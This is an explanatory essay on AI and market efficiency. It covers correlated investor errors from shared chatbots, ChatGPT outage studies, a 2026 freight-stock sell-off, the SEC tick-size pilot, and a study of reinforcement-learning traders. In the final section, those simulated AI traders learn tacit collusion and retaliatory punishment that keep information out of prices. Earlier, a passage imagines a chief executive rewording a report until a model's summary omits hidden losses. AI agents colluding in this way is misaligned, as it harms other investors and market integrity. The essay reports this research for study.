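Markets depend on investors making different mistakes. If one investor values a company $10 too high and another values it $10 too low, their trades roughly cancel out. The typical error of the average opinion is

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

where n is the number of investors, s is the typical error of each one, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With 100 independent investors who are each typically $10 out, the average is out by only about $1. Suppose they all start using the same AI model, which cuts each investor's typical error to $6 but raises the correlation to 0.5. The average is now out by about $4.30. Every investor has become better informed, and the price has become less accurate.

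*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a theoretical model in which market efficiency first rises and then falls as more investors adopt AI, because their orders carry more information but their errors also become more alike. The paper finds signs of the initial rise in data from ChatGPT outages, when prices took longer to absorb news. Qiang Cheng also distinguished between limited and widespread use. He told Lee that the benefits his team found came from a fairly small number of users, and that if nearly everyone relied on a single tool, there would "only be one voice in the market".

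There is some evidence that ChatGPT makes investors more alike. Xiaoxue He measured how much of the movement in share prices a single common pattern could explain. During ChatGPT outages, this share fell from 20.8% to 14.1% within industries and from 17.0% to 11.4% across the whole market. Three measures of disagreement about individual companies rose during outages, but they infer disagreement from unusual trading volume rather than from surveys of investors.

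Private investors tend to buy shares that have fallen overnight and sell those that have risen, which steadies prices. This tendency was about five or six times as strong during ChatGPT outages. However, their orders became more erratic from one interval to the next but no less one-sided, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT leads many private investors to sell the same company's shares at once.

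Agreement among traders does no harm if their shared opinion is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market of random traders and AI agents that all ran the same model. As agents replaced random traders, prices stayed closer to the shares' true value. But those agents had judged that value accurately, and a chatbot with an outdated article about a real company may misjudge what its shares are worth.

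Investors who use different models may also disagree. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), a different research team, gave the same news headlines to six leading models and found that their predictions of share returns differed substantially. The differences came from how the models reasoned about causes, not just from chance. Trading was also higher when the models disagreed more. The differences between models are reassuring only if investors use a range of them, and in April 2025 ChatGPT still had 77% of the traffic to the 60 most popular AI tools, according to figures that Xiaoxue He cites.

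AI can also influence investors who never use a chatbot. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, used detection software to find AI-written posts on two investment sites. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, the spread of opinion among commenters fell 10% in the ten days after AI-written articles appeared. The opinions in those articles also predicted share returns a week ahead, with no later reversal. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with no such review, commenters tended to pick up the mood of AI-written posts, but their opinions did not converge. Heavier trading and larger price swings followed. The study can't prove that AI caused these differences, because people may use AI to write about shares that are already attracting attention. But its results suggest that agreement among readers is more useful when somebody has checked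 what they are reading.

### What the outages leave out

None of the outage studies shows what investors asked ChatGPT or what it told them, so they can't distinguish an investor who asked about a company's debts from one who asked for a share tip. They also have no data on individual accounts, so they can't link a particular answer to a particular sale.

Switching between AI tools is a growing problem for this method. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, Lu, Xu and Vulicevic use outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 in *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026). They separate severe outages at one provider from those that hit several at once. ChatGPT's users can switch to another tool if it fails alone, but most have no alternative if all three fail, since the three account for nearly 80% of usage. They focus on outages that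 coincide with company news and last beyond the market's close, and compare each share's performance with that of similar shares.

Researchers will have plenty of new outages to study. The number of days with serious disruption at four large AI services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But many of these disruptions came during surges in demand, so researchers will have to check that market events didn't cause those surges. OpenAI's reports give the causes of 11 of the 21 earlier ChatGPT outages, including software bugs and power failures, and none of those causes was related to share prices.

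The ChatGPT data also end in 2024, before Robinhood let AI agents place orders. If agents now do a noticeable share of the trading, volume should fall within seconds of an outage instead of half an hour later.

### What this means for exit

In the four layers of delegation, these investors have handed over part of the search for information but still make the decision themselves. Even this partial delegation changes what other traders can infer from a sale. If the same summary prompts 500 people to sell, their sales may reflect little more than one opinion of the managers, as with Robinhood agents that share a model.

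When investors share a model, a company's managers can also find it easier to avoid detection. Suppose 20 large shareholders study a company independently, and each has a 10% chance of noticing that the chief executive is hiding losses. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they all rely instead on one model that is three times as likely to notice as any of them, the chance of detection is only 30%, because they all miss the losses whenever the model does. In the earlier example, the threat of exit failed once that chance fell below two-thirds.

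Real shareholders are unlikely to depend on one model so completely. Qiang Cheng points out that large institutions usually use several, and some of their analysts still read the accounts. But a chief executive who knows which model most shareholders use could run a draft of the annual report through it and keep rewriting until the model's summary no longer mentions the losses.

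## The trucking sell-off of 12 February 2026

On 12 February 2026 investors sold shares in American freight companies so heavily that some had their worst day on record. The companies' managers had done nothing new that morning, and the apparent cause was an announcement from a tiny company that had sold karaoke machines until recently.

### What happened

Algorhythm Holdings, a Florida company, was called The Singing Machine Company until 2024, when it moved into freight software. It was worth about $6 million and had lost nearly $3 million on sales of less than $2 million in its latest reported quarter, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

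At 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before the New York market opened, Algorhythm announced that its SemiCab software was helping customers handle 300 to 400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. It said one person could manage more than 2,000 loads a year with SemiCab, compared with about 500 for a typical freight broker. Investors feared that software could do the work of brokers, who find trucks for businesses with goods to move.

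By midday some freight companies' shares had fallen more than 20%. C.H. Robinson, a large freight broker, was down 24% at its lowest and closed down 15%. Landstar lost 16% and the Russell 3000 Trucking Index lost 6.6%. Seventeen of the 20 companies in the Dow Jones Transportation Average also fell, and together they lost $17.4 billion of market value (Dezember and Berger, *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*), about 2,900 times what Algorhythm was worth.

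There was little evidence for the claim. SemiCab was arranging thousands of loads a month in India but had no software customers in the United States yet, whereas C.H. Robinson handled more than 100,000 shipments a day. So many people tried to download Algorhythm's ten-page white paper that the company's website crashed. Few managed to read it, so most of the sellers must have acted on the headline or the falling prices.

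In the days before the trucking sell-off, investors had already sold shares in software companies, insurance brokers and property firms for fear that AI would take their business, and the S&P 500 fell 1.57% on the day itself (Edwards, 2026, *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold*). Freight shares had also become expensive. C.H. Robinson had closed at a record $200.59 on 6 February (Assis, *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty*). Analysts' average price target was only about $196.

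### How far the shares recovered

The recovery began the same afternoon, as traders and analysts traced the panic to Algorhythm. The next day several analysts advised clients to buy shares in freight brokers, according to Root's *How a Former Karaoke Company Slammed Freight Stocks*. One of them, Christopher Kuhn of Benchmark, pointed out that C.H. Robinson had already used AI agents for millions of shipments. An exchange-traded fund of transport shares that had dropped 7.7% cut its loss to 2.4% by the end of that day, according to MarketBeat's *AI Broke the Trucks* (2026), but C.H. Robinson still finished the week down more than 10%.

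On the afternoon of 23 February, C.H. Robinson was trading at $178.44, down 6.1% on the day, Parmar and Sarkar reported for Reuters. This implies that it had closed at about $190 on 20 February, 5% below its record. The shares had therefore recovered most of their 12 February loss in five trading days. A second scare then reversed much of that recovery, two days after a firm called Citrini Research published a gloomy account of AI replacing office workers.

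The alarm mattered less over a longer period. Freight rates rose, and the trucking index set a series of records in 2026. Even after a bad July, it was up 28% for the year, against 9.7% for the broader Russell 3000, according to Claims Journal's *Trucking Stocks Fall on Legal Risk in Worst Month Since Tariffs* (2026). Algorhythm's shares closed at $1.08 on the day of the sell-off, up 30%. By early September they were trading at about $0.21, according to Lincoln's *Algorhythm (NASDAQ:RIME) Trading Down 11.4%* (2026). In October the company was promoting a way to generate electricity from wood (Algorhythm, 2026).

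### Who sold

Overdrive's *Will AI kill brokerages?* (2026) attributes the selling to "AI traders themselves", citing unnamed market watchers. MarketBeat blames high-speed trading programs. Neither gives data, and no public data show who sold.

The available figures cover the whole market and sort investors by type, not by how they make decisions. In the week of the sell-off, hedge funds bought slightly more US shares than they sold, according to a Goldman Sachs note described in Reuters' *Hedge funds buy a record amount of Asia equities* (2026). The following week, they sold shares worldwide at the fastest rate since April 2025, Hedgeweek reported. Over February, hedge funds bought a net $8.0 billion of shares, while other institutions sold a net $61.3 billion and private investors a net $5.3 billion, according to Scheid (2026). A hedge fund that bought technology shares that month may have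 sold trucking shares on the 12th, and a person or a model could have made either decision.

The timing of the fall offers some clues, because each kind of seller would probably have left a different pattern.

| Main sellers | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that trade on news | Most of the fall within seconds or minutes | Some shares were still down more than 20% at midday |
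| Quantitative funds | Selling of shares that have something measurable in common, such as a steep recent rise | C.H. Robinson and RXO, another broker, had risen 22% and 29% since New Year, but they also had the most to fear from the software |
| People | A fall over several hours, then a partial recovery as they checked the claim | Both happened |

The last explanation fits only slightly better than the others. Programs that sell whatever is already falling would also have spread the decline over several hours, and a news-reading program could have started a fall that people continued. Second-by-second prices from that morning would show how quickly the selling began, but not whether a sale at eleven o'clock came from a quantitative fund or a frightened fund manager.

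Algorhythm had made a similar claim on Monday, three days earlier, when it announced that SemiCab had cut the distance trucks drive empty by 70%, but no comparable sell-off followed. If programs had simply been scanning for claims about AI and freight, they would probably have sold then too. But Thursday's announcement was about staff numbers, which may have prompted both people and programs to sell.

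The sellers, whether people or models, also picked out the kinds of company that stood to lose. Brokers and similar firms lost around 15%, while companies that own trucks lost around 5%, according to FreightWaves' *TL stocks take wild ride into, out of Q4 earnings season*. This makes sense, because software can plan a journey but can't drive the truck. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern after other AI news that winter. Trading rose sharply even in the study's comparison group, but only companies with certain business models suffered large price falls.

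Buyers matter as much as sellers in a fall like this. ZeroHedge's *Logistics Stocks Crater As “AI Scare Trade” Crushes Sector, Slams Broader Market* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs trader who said that investors' unwillingness to buy stood out that week, and that selling was lighter than prices suggested. Selling may not have been light in C.H. Robinson, whose trading volume was more than double the average on 13 February and much higher still the day before. But some of that volume may have come from market makers passing the same shares along.

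### A false alarm in 2013

News-reading programs are much older than chatbots. Fortune (2013) described services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that turned articles into data for trading programs. The services scored individual words by how positive or negative they were, and the programs added up the scores. If "bankruptcy" counted as −5 and "profit" as +2, an article with one of each would score −3, and a program might sell.

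On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of an explosion at the White House. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped about 140 points, or 1%, within minutes, and recovered just as fast. Because the report came from a trusted source, a program needed only to recognise a few words in it to sell stocks across the market.

The trucking sale needed more reasoning. Algorhythm's announcement used positive language about growth and productivity, so a program of the 2013 kind would have scored it as good news, at least for Algorhythm. To sell C.H. Robinson's shares, a person or a model had to infer that Algorhythm's good news was bad news for C.H. Robinson. Language models can make this inference in seconds, which gives some support to the idea that AI was involved, but anyone who follows freight could also make it easily.

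The two alarms also ended differently. People could confirm within minutes that the White House was still standing, which left no reason for prices to stay down, but nobody could establish in an afternoon whether software would replace freight brokers. Citigroup's Ariel Rosa doubted that Algorhythm would be the company to do it, but thought it fairly likely that somebody would eventually try. Some of the fall may therefore have been a reasonable response to a real risk that the announcement brought to mind.

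### What the safeguards can stop

Exchanges and regulators have several ways to interrupt trading when prices move too fast or a program goes wrong.

*Trading pauses* stop everyone at once. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 1.57% fall on 12 February was far too small to trigger a pause. The exchange that lists a company can also halt trading in its shares while the company publishes important news. This could have applied to Algorhythm, but not to C.H. Robinson, which had no news to publish.

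*Price bands* apply to each company's shares separately. For most of the day, a large US company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so it stops a sudden plunge but not a steady decline. A share that loses 4% every five minutes will be down about 22% after half an hour without reaching the edge.

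Bands are useful against programs that sell regardless of price. Suppose a fund sets a program to sell a large holding at 10% of the market's volume, with no minimum price. When a million shares a minute are being traded, it sells 100,000. If nervous market makers then start passing shares quickly among themselves and volume triples, the program sells 300,000 a minute, although no new investors have arrived to buy them. This faster selling makes the market makers more nervous still. A five-minute pause breaks the loop and gives buyers time to notice that the shares are cheap.

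*The US market access rule* applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Their systems must automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or whose price or size looks like a mistake. If a trader means to sell 10,000 shares and types 10 million, the broker's system should reject the order. None of these checks covers the reason for an order, so a fund's deliberate order to sell 10,000 shares of C.H. Robinson because of a karaoke company would pass them all.

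The EU requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have a stop switch that can cancel all of their outstanding orders on every trading venue at once in an emergency. This limits the harm a faulty program can do, but somebody at the firm has to realise the program is faulty, and cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades.

All four safeguards respond to the size, speed or apparent error of trading, not to the seller's reasons. Five minutes was plenty of time to check the story about the White House, but evaluating a white paper on freight software takes far longer.

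### What the managers could learn from it

An investor who sold C.H. Robinson because AI might ruin its business did exit, but as with Bridgewater's macro trades, the resulting loss had little to do with how the managers behaved. J.B. Hunt fell less than the brokers because it owns trucks, not because its managers had been more honest or careful.

Such a scare weakens the threat of exit mainly by making other sales harder to interpret. In the earlier example, an informed owner's sale lowered the price by $6, enough to deter the manager. If scares become so common that other traders treat half of all such sales as panic, the same sale might lower the price by only $3. The manager, with 1 million shares, would then misbehave because the $4 million gain would exceed the $3 million loss.

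Managers can also dismiss the selling. C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, called it a "short-term reaction" and said the company would go further into AI. He was probably right that the reaction was short-term, but the chief executive of a badly run company could say the same.

The recovery is some evidence that human judgment still corrects prices. People called Algorhythm, found out how small it was and told their clients to buy. But neither the buyers nor the sellers have been identified, and some programs buy automatically after a sharp fall, as Robinhood's sample instruction would. Human scrutiny also took time to have its full effect, since C.H. Robinson was still down 15% at the close, hours after traders had found the source of the panic. J.P. Morgan's Brian Ossenbeck expected the doubts to linger, because companies that AI might disrupt would now have to prove that it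 wouldn't.

Two later falls in C.H. Robinson's shares had more to do with the company itself.

| 2026 | What happened | Fall in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Algorhythm publicised its software | 15% in a day |
| July | A Texas jury found against C.H. Robinson in a preliminary verdict, in a case about brokers' liability for injuries caused by the truckers they hire | 21% over the month |
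| 5 October | C.H. Robinson agreed to buy RXO for $5.8 billion | 10% in early trading |

The July fall partly reflected disappointing results across the industry, but the legal risk gave investors a reason to care how carefully brokers choose truckers. The October fall is closest to the theory, in which owners sell because they dislike an acquisition their managers make. Reuters' *C.H. Robinson to buy for US$5.8 billion in truck broking expansion* (2026) gives terms that imply a C.H. Robinson share price of about $152 before the announcement, so a chief executive with a million shares would have lost about $15 million on paper that morning. Some sellers may have had no opinion of the deal. RXO's owners were to receive part of their payment in C.H. Robinson shares, and traders who buy a target's shares in such a bid often sell the bidder's shares to hedge.

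Even so, the shares fell less in early trading after a purchase that the managers had chosen themselves than they had in a day after the karaoke company's announcement. By October, C.H. Robinson had also cut staff as AI agents took over pricing shipments and arranging deliveries. The investors who sold in February had been right that AI would change freight broking, but C.H. Robinson, itself a broker, was the one using the technology.

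## What the US tick-size pilot showed about algorithms and prices

An SEC experiment gives better evidence of how algorithms affect prices than the trucking sell-off, in which the sellers are unknown. From October 2016, the SEC raised the tick size, the smallest step between quoted prices, from 1 cent to 5 cents for about 1,200 small companies. Algorithmic trading in their shares fell, and researchers could compare these companies with similar ones that kept the 1-cent tick.

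### Why fast algorithms might discourage research

Suppose a fund owns 200,000 shares in a small retailer, priced at $50 each. It spends $1.2 million on research and finds that the chief executive has been hiding losses, so the shares are worth only $40. If the fund can sell at an average of $48, it avoids a loss of $8 a share, or $1.6 million, which more than covers the research. But it has to sell in small pieces, and fast algorithms may detect the pattern and sell ahead of it. If the fund then gets only $45 on average, it saves $1 million, less than the research cost, so it has little reason to investigate the next company.

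The algorithms can do this without knowing anything about the retailer. Charles Lee, an accounting professor at Stanford, compared them to "gnats on an elephant" in an interview for *The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021). Market-making programs can also hurt the fund without selling ahead of it. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) explains that algorithms can screen incoming orders to avoid trading with well-informed investors.

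In the theory of exit, the main danger is that algorithmic trading lowers q, the chance that an owner notices misbehaviour. An informed owner's sale still lowers the price, perhaps sooner than before, but fewer owners learn anything that would lead them to sell. Yadav (2015), in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets*, argued that share prices would become a worse guide to how well companies use their capital.

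### How the pilot worked

Congress wanted the pilot to test whether a wider price step would make it more profitable to trade small companies' shares, and so attract more market makers. According to the SEC's *Tick Size Pilot Program*, companies qualified if they were worth $3 billion or less, had a share price of at least $2 and had no more than a million shares changing hands a day. The treated companies were split into three groups of about 400 each, with slightly different trading rules. Researchers usually combine the groups because their results were similar.

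A wider step makes it more expensive to get ahead of other orders. If the best offer to buy a share is $20.00, a program can get ahead of it by bidding $20.01 when the step is 1 cent, but has to bid $20.05 when the step is 5 cents. Quotes also change less often, so there is less to gain from reacting first.

Lee and Watts used four indirect measures of algorithmic trading. They compared the change at treated companies with the change at the others.

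| Measure | Treated companies before the pilot | Effect of the wider step |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in lots of fewer than 100 shares | 17.1% of volume | Down 1.4 percentage points |
| Cancelled orders per trade | 35.7 | Down 4.4 |
| Shares traded as a proportion of shares ordered | 3.0% | Up 0.6 percentage points |
| Average trade | 98.6 shares | Up 4.3 shares |

All four changes point to less algorithmic trading, because algorithms tend to trade in small lots and cancel most of their orders. Relative to their starting levels, the changes ranged from about 4% to 19% and averaged 11%. None of the measures is a direct count of algorithms' trades, so the average doesn't show that algorithms traded 11% fewer shares.

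### How much earnings news reached prices early

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, had already devised a way to measure how much investors find out before a company reports its earnings:

jump ratio = price change around the announcement ÷ price change over the month up to and including it

Suppose bad results take a share from $50 to $40. If the price has fallen to $44 before the announcement, the remaining $4 of the $10 fall gives a jump ratio of 0.4. If it has fallen only to $47, the ratio is 0.7, which suggests that investors had discovered less for themselves. The median ratio for the pilot companies was 0.47.

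Weller's data covered 54,879 company-quarters. Each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading was associated with 9 to 13% less information in prices before announcements. In the first example, an increase of that size would shrink the $6 fall before the announcement to between $5.20 and $5.50.

Weller used differences in share prices to separate cause from coincidence. One cent is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, so algorithms trade more in shares with high prices. But companies with high share prices may differ from others in ways that also affect research. The pilot avoids this problem because the SEC chose the treated companies at random.

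Lee and Watts found that treated companies' share prices began to reflect coming earnings better. When the coming earnings surprise was one standard deviation larger, the shares rose by about an extra 1% over the quarter before the announcement. The wider tick size also cut the average price move over the first two days after the announcement, which had been 5.8%, by 0.4 percentage points. This was probably because more of the news was already in the price. A slower market reaction could also explain the smaller move, but Lee and Watts found no sign that prices took longer to finish adjusting afterwards.

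The jump ratio fell by 4 to 5%, in line with Weller's result, but the change was at best marginally significant. The summary of the version published in 2021 omits this finding and keeps the others.

Lee and Watts also looked for direct evidence of investors' research by counting visits to companies' pages on EDGAR, the SEC's online archive of company filings. The count excludes robots, a rare attempt in market data to separate people from programs. Visits rose by 1 to 4% in the days before earnings announcements, or about four extra page views per company over 20 trading days. The increase is tiny, although investors also do research elsewhere. The same count today could miss an investor who has an AI system read the filings.

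### Whether managers followed prices more closely

A share price can predict profits well and still tell the company's managers nothing new, for instance if investors have merely read what the managers wrote in their own filings. Ye, Zheng and Zhu, in *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, therefore studied what managers did. They compared 766 treated companies with 750 others, using a standard relationship:

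next year's investment ÷ assets = k × Q + other influences

Investment here includes research and development, Q is again market value relative to assets, and k measures how closely investment follows the share price. Before the pilot, k was about 1.4% at the treated companies. During the pilot, it rose by 0.82 percentage points relative to the control companies, a 58% increase.

If the shares of a company with $1 billion of assets gain $100 million in value, its Q rises by 0.1. Such a gain was associated with about $1.4 million of extra investment the following year before the pilot, and about $2.2 million during it. The average company in the sample invested 11% of its assets a year, or about $112 million for a company of this size, so the effect was small even after the 58% increase.

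The link between prices and investment strengthened at the treated companies, and rising demand can't easily explain why. Investors and managers can both see demand rising, which may make prices and investment move together, but this was true of both groups. The two groups had behaved alike in the four years before the pilot, and the gap between them widened in the pilot's second year. Treated companies' investment also didn't become more sensitive to their cash flow, which one might expect if they had simply become more willing to invest when business was good.

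The increase was concentrated in companies where algorithmic trading fell most and visits to EDGAR rose most. This supports the idea that less algorithmic trading led to more research, which gave managers more to learn from. The evidence is weaker than the main result because the SEC randomly chose which companies got the wider step, but how much algorithmic trading each company lost was not random.

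Ye and colleagues also looked at what happened after managers announced their planned spending on buildings and equipment. At treated companies during the pilot, a 10% fall in the share price around the announcement was associated with spending about 7% below the plan. This is the closest the pilot comes to showing exit, where investors sell because they dislike a plan and managers respond by cutting it back. But the test uses just 749 forecasts, and the difference from the control companies is only marginally significant.

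Guiding managers is also different from disciplining them. Most of the increase came from growing companies and from those whose profits depend heavily on the wider economy or energy prices. Outsiders may well know more than managers about these conditions. If a furniture maker's shares fall because investors expect fewer house sales, its managers might sensibly postpone a new factory, but the fall isn't a judgment on how they have run the company. Ye and colleagues cite theoretical work in which news about the future makes a share price less useful for judging what managers have already done.

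Other studies of the pilot offer evidence closer to the question of whether investors discipline managers. Ahmed, Li and Xu (2020), in *Tick Size and Financial Reporting Quality in Small-Cap Firms*, found that the wider tick size affected the quality of treated companies' accounts, which Ye and colleagues describe as an improvement. Managers would be expected to improve their accounts if they thought investors were more likely to catch misreporting. According to *Tick Size and Earnings Guidance in Small-Cap Firms* (2023), treated companies also published fewer earnings forecasts, partly because investors were doing more of their own research.

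### Why fast traders can also improve prices

Other evidence favours algorithmic trading. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, a study of 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011, found that algorithmic trading generally made prices more efficient, although it increased short-term price swings. It also reduced trading costs for large investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms take away those investors' profits from research.

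These findings are mostly compatible with the pilot's because they cover different lengths of time. The trades that Brogaard and colleagues studied predicted price changes over the next few seconds, while Weller looked at periods of up to a month before an announcement.

Suppose again that bad results will take a share from $50 to $40. In a market full of fast algorithms, research might bring the price down to $45 beforehand, and the algorithms might bring it down the other $5 within a second of the announcement. With fewer algorithms, research might bring it down to $44, and the last $4 might take a minute. The second market's price is less accurate for that minute, but it was a dollar closer to $40 for days or weeks beforehand, which is more useful to a manager deciding whether to build a factory.

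The type of algorithm matters too. Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2025), in *The good and evil of algos*, distinguished programs that post offers and wait, as market makers do, from programs that accept other traders' offers. They used the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of Autoquote, an automated quoting system that predates the pilot, to identify cause and effect. Programs that posted offers encouraged research, managers' investment followed share prices more closely, and companies' operating performance improved. Programs that accepted offers had the opposite effects.

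Brogaard and colleagues had found that high-frequency traders make prices more efficient by accepting other traders' offers. Such an order can therefore correct a price now but discourage research that would have improved next month's price.

Researchers still disagree about the overall effect of algorithmic trading. Aliyev and colleagues found in an earlier version of their paper, *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-To-Price Sensitivity* (2022), that algorithmic trading as a whole helped managers learn from prices. Yan (2019), in a doctoral thesis at Duke University, found that algorithmic trading made investment less responsive to share prices and that companies performed worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. Ye and colleagues' result agrees with Yan's and has the advantage of coming from a randomised experiment.

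### What else the wider step changed

The pilot randomised the price step rather than the use of algorithms, and the step also changed the cost of trading. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.24% of the share price, or about 5 cents on a $20 share, and trading volume fell by about 18%. Two studies that Lee and Watts cite found that trading became more expensive for small investors but cheaper for institutions, which could find more shares on offer at each price. Institutions might have done more research because trading on it cost them less, even if no algorithm had detected their orders.

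Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2019) found that the wider tick size also lowered share prices by 1.75 to 3.2% at treated companies whose buying and selling prices had been close together. Higher trading costs explained only a small part of the fall. The wider tick size may have raised these companies' cost of capital while making their share prices better informed.

These side effects have conflicting implications for the threat of exit. Bharath and colleagues linked the narrower price step introduced in 2001 to a stronger threat, and the pilot partly reversed that change for small companies. But a large shareholder cares most about the cost of selling a whole block, so if institutions' costs fell, the wider step may have strengthened the threat.

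It is unclear how far these findings apply to large companies, because the average company in Lee and Watts's sample was worth $774 million. Managers of small companies often have less precise information of their own, as Ye and colleagues point out, so they have more to learn from the share price. The study of 42 markets found greater benefits from algorithmic trading in large companies' shares than in small ones', so the harm to research may be mostly limited to small companies. The pilot also ended in 2018, before investors could use chatbots to read company reports. Chatbots may have made it worthwhile again to research some companies.

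### The planned half-cent step

US regulators have since moved in the opposite direction. In September 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for certain shares priced at $1 or more, according to its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026). A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the new rules by exchanges and others in October 2025. The SEC has nevertheless postponed the change to November 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules*. It could propose broader changes to its trading rules in early 2027, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026).

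If the pilot's results also hold for smaller steps, a half-cent step would bring more algorithmic trading and less research. Citadel Securities' *Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) proposes an experiment that could test this. The SEC would replace the rule with a two-year pilot in 60 of the most easily traded shares, and half of them, chosen at random, would get the half-cent step. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a commercial interest in the outcome, but its proposal would provide evidence from heavily traded shares, which the first pilot left out.

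It lists measures of trading, such as the gap between buying and selling prices and how often quotes change. They don't include research by investors or spending by managers, although the exchanges could add others. Even then, 30 treated companies would probably be too few to show whether managers invest differently, since Ye and colleagues needed 766.

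## Simulated AI traders that learn to hold back information

Dou and colleagues simulated trading programs that, unlike most of the algorithms in the tick-size pilot, had information about what they were trading. Each program was given an asset's exact value and had to learn how to trade on it. The programs learned to trade too lightly, which raised their profits and kept some of their information out of the price. They did this without communicating or being told to cooperate.

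### Why informed traders hold back

The simulations build on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round, a few informed traders know an asset's value, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all these orders and sets the price from it:

price = expected value + λ × total orders

Purchases count as positive and sales as negative, and λ (lambda) is how far the price moves for each share ordered. If noise traders' orders rarely add up to more than 100,000 shares either way, total sales of 80,000 could easily be noise, but sales of 700,000 almost certainly mean somebody has bad news. An informed trader who sells more therefore reveals more to the market maker and gets a worse price.

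Suppose two funds discover that a share trading at $50 is worth only $40, and the price falls by $1 for every 100,000 shares sold. If we ignore noise, each fund gains the difference between the sale price and $40 on every share it sells.

| | Shares sold by each fund | Price | Gain for each fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funds compete | 333,000 | $43.33 | $1.11 million |
| Both hold back | 250,000 | $45.00 | $1.25 million |
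| Only the first holds back | 250,000 and 375,000 | $43.75 | $0.94 million and $1.41 million |

The funds earn 12.5% more if both hold back, as a cartel would, but each can then gain by selling more, which people find hard to resist. Explicit collusion is also illegal, and Yan Ji, who co-wrote the study, told HKUST Business School Magazine that informed investors can't easily monitor each other.

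Dou and colleagues made two main changes to Kyle's model. First, the informed traders meet repeatedly, and each round they trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Second, the model adds a group of investors who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, without asking why it moved. These could be private investors who follow price charts, or pension funds that buy options as insurance. When this group is large, the market maker can pass most orders on to it and focuses less on working out the asset's true value. Informed traders can then trade larger amounts, and the price mostly reflects their orders.

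### How the programs learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards. The study uses a simple kind called Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of estimates, one for each order it could place in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

Q(s,x) ← (1 − a)Q(s,x) + a[profit + r × max Q(s′,x′)]

Here s is the situation, made up of the last round's price and value and the current round's value. The order the program placed is x, and Q(s,x) is its estimate of the profit from that order and everything that follows. The next round's situation is s′, and max Q(s′,x′) is the highest estimate for any order x′ the program could place in it. The discount factor r makes later profits count for less, and a is the weight on the newest result. The study's main runs use r = 0.95 and a = 0.01.

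Suppose the estimate for an order is $22 million, the order earns $1.4 million, and the best estimate in the next situation is $23 million. This round alone implies a value of 1.4 + 0.95 × 23 = $23.25 million for the order. The updated estimate is 0.99 × 22 + 0.01 × 23.25, or about $22.01 million, so one good round barely changes it.

At first the program places orders at random to see what they earn, but it gradually shifts to choosing the order with the highest estimate. In the main runs, two programs each filled in a table of 46,500 entries, none of which described the other program. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

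### Punishment after large price moves

When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to punish heavy trading. Both began by trading heavily because bold orders had done well in the early random phase. Against each other, bold orders earned little, so the programs' estimates for them fell. Occasional experiments then showed that a cautious order paid well after a round in which the price had moved only moderately. Cautious orders kept price moves moderate, so the same situation recurred and the estimates for cautious orders rose further. After a large price move, a bold order was still the best choice.

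When one program traded heavily, it therefore set off a round of heavy trading by both, which cost the first program money. Economists described a similar strategy for cartels in 1984, but these programs learned it without reasoning about their rivals.

The researchers tested this by forcing one trained program to trade more heavily for a single round. It made money at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded heavily and lost. Random orders also triggered retaliation. One equal to 2.5% of a program's usual order set off much the same response as one of 15%, though one of 0.25% had no effect. The strongest evidence came from new runs in which the programs couldn't detect heavy trading because they weren't given the last round's price. In those runs, their extra profits disappeared.

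In this setting, the programs captured about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make, so their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

### Bold orders abandoned after bad luck

When there was a lot of noise, or few investors ignored the news, the programs still held back, but for a different reason. In the table, a fund whose rival holds back earns about $160,000 more from a bold order ($1.41 million) than from a cautious one ($1.25 million). Suppose noise traders happen to sell heavily in the same rounds as the program, so that three bold orders in a row each lose $5 million. With a = 0.01, these losses lower the program's estimate for the bold order by about $190,000, which puts it below the estimate for the cautious order. The program then stops placing bold orders, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate.

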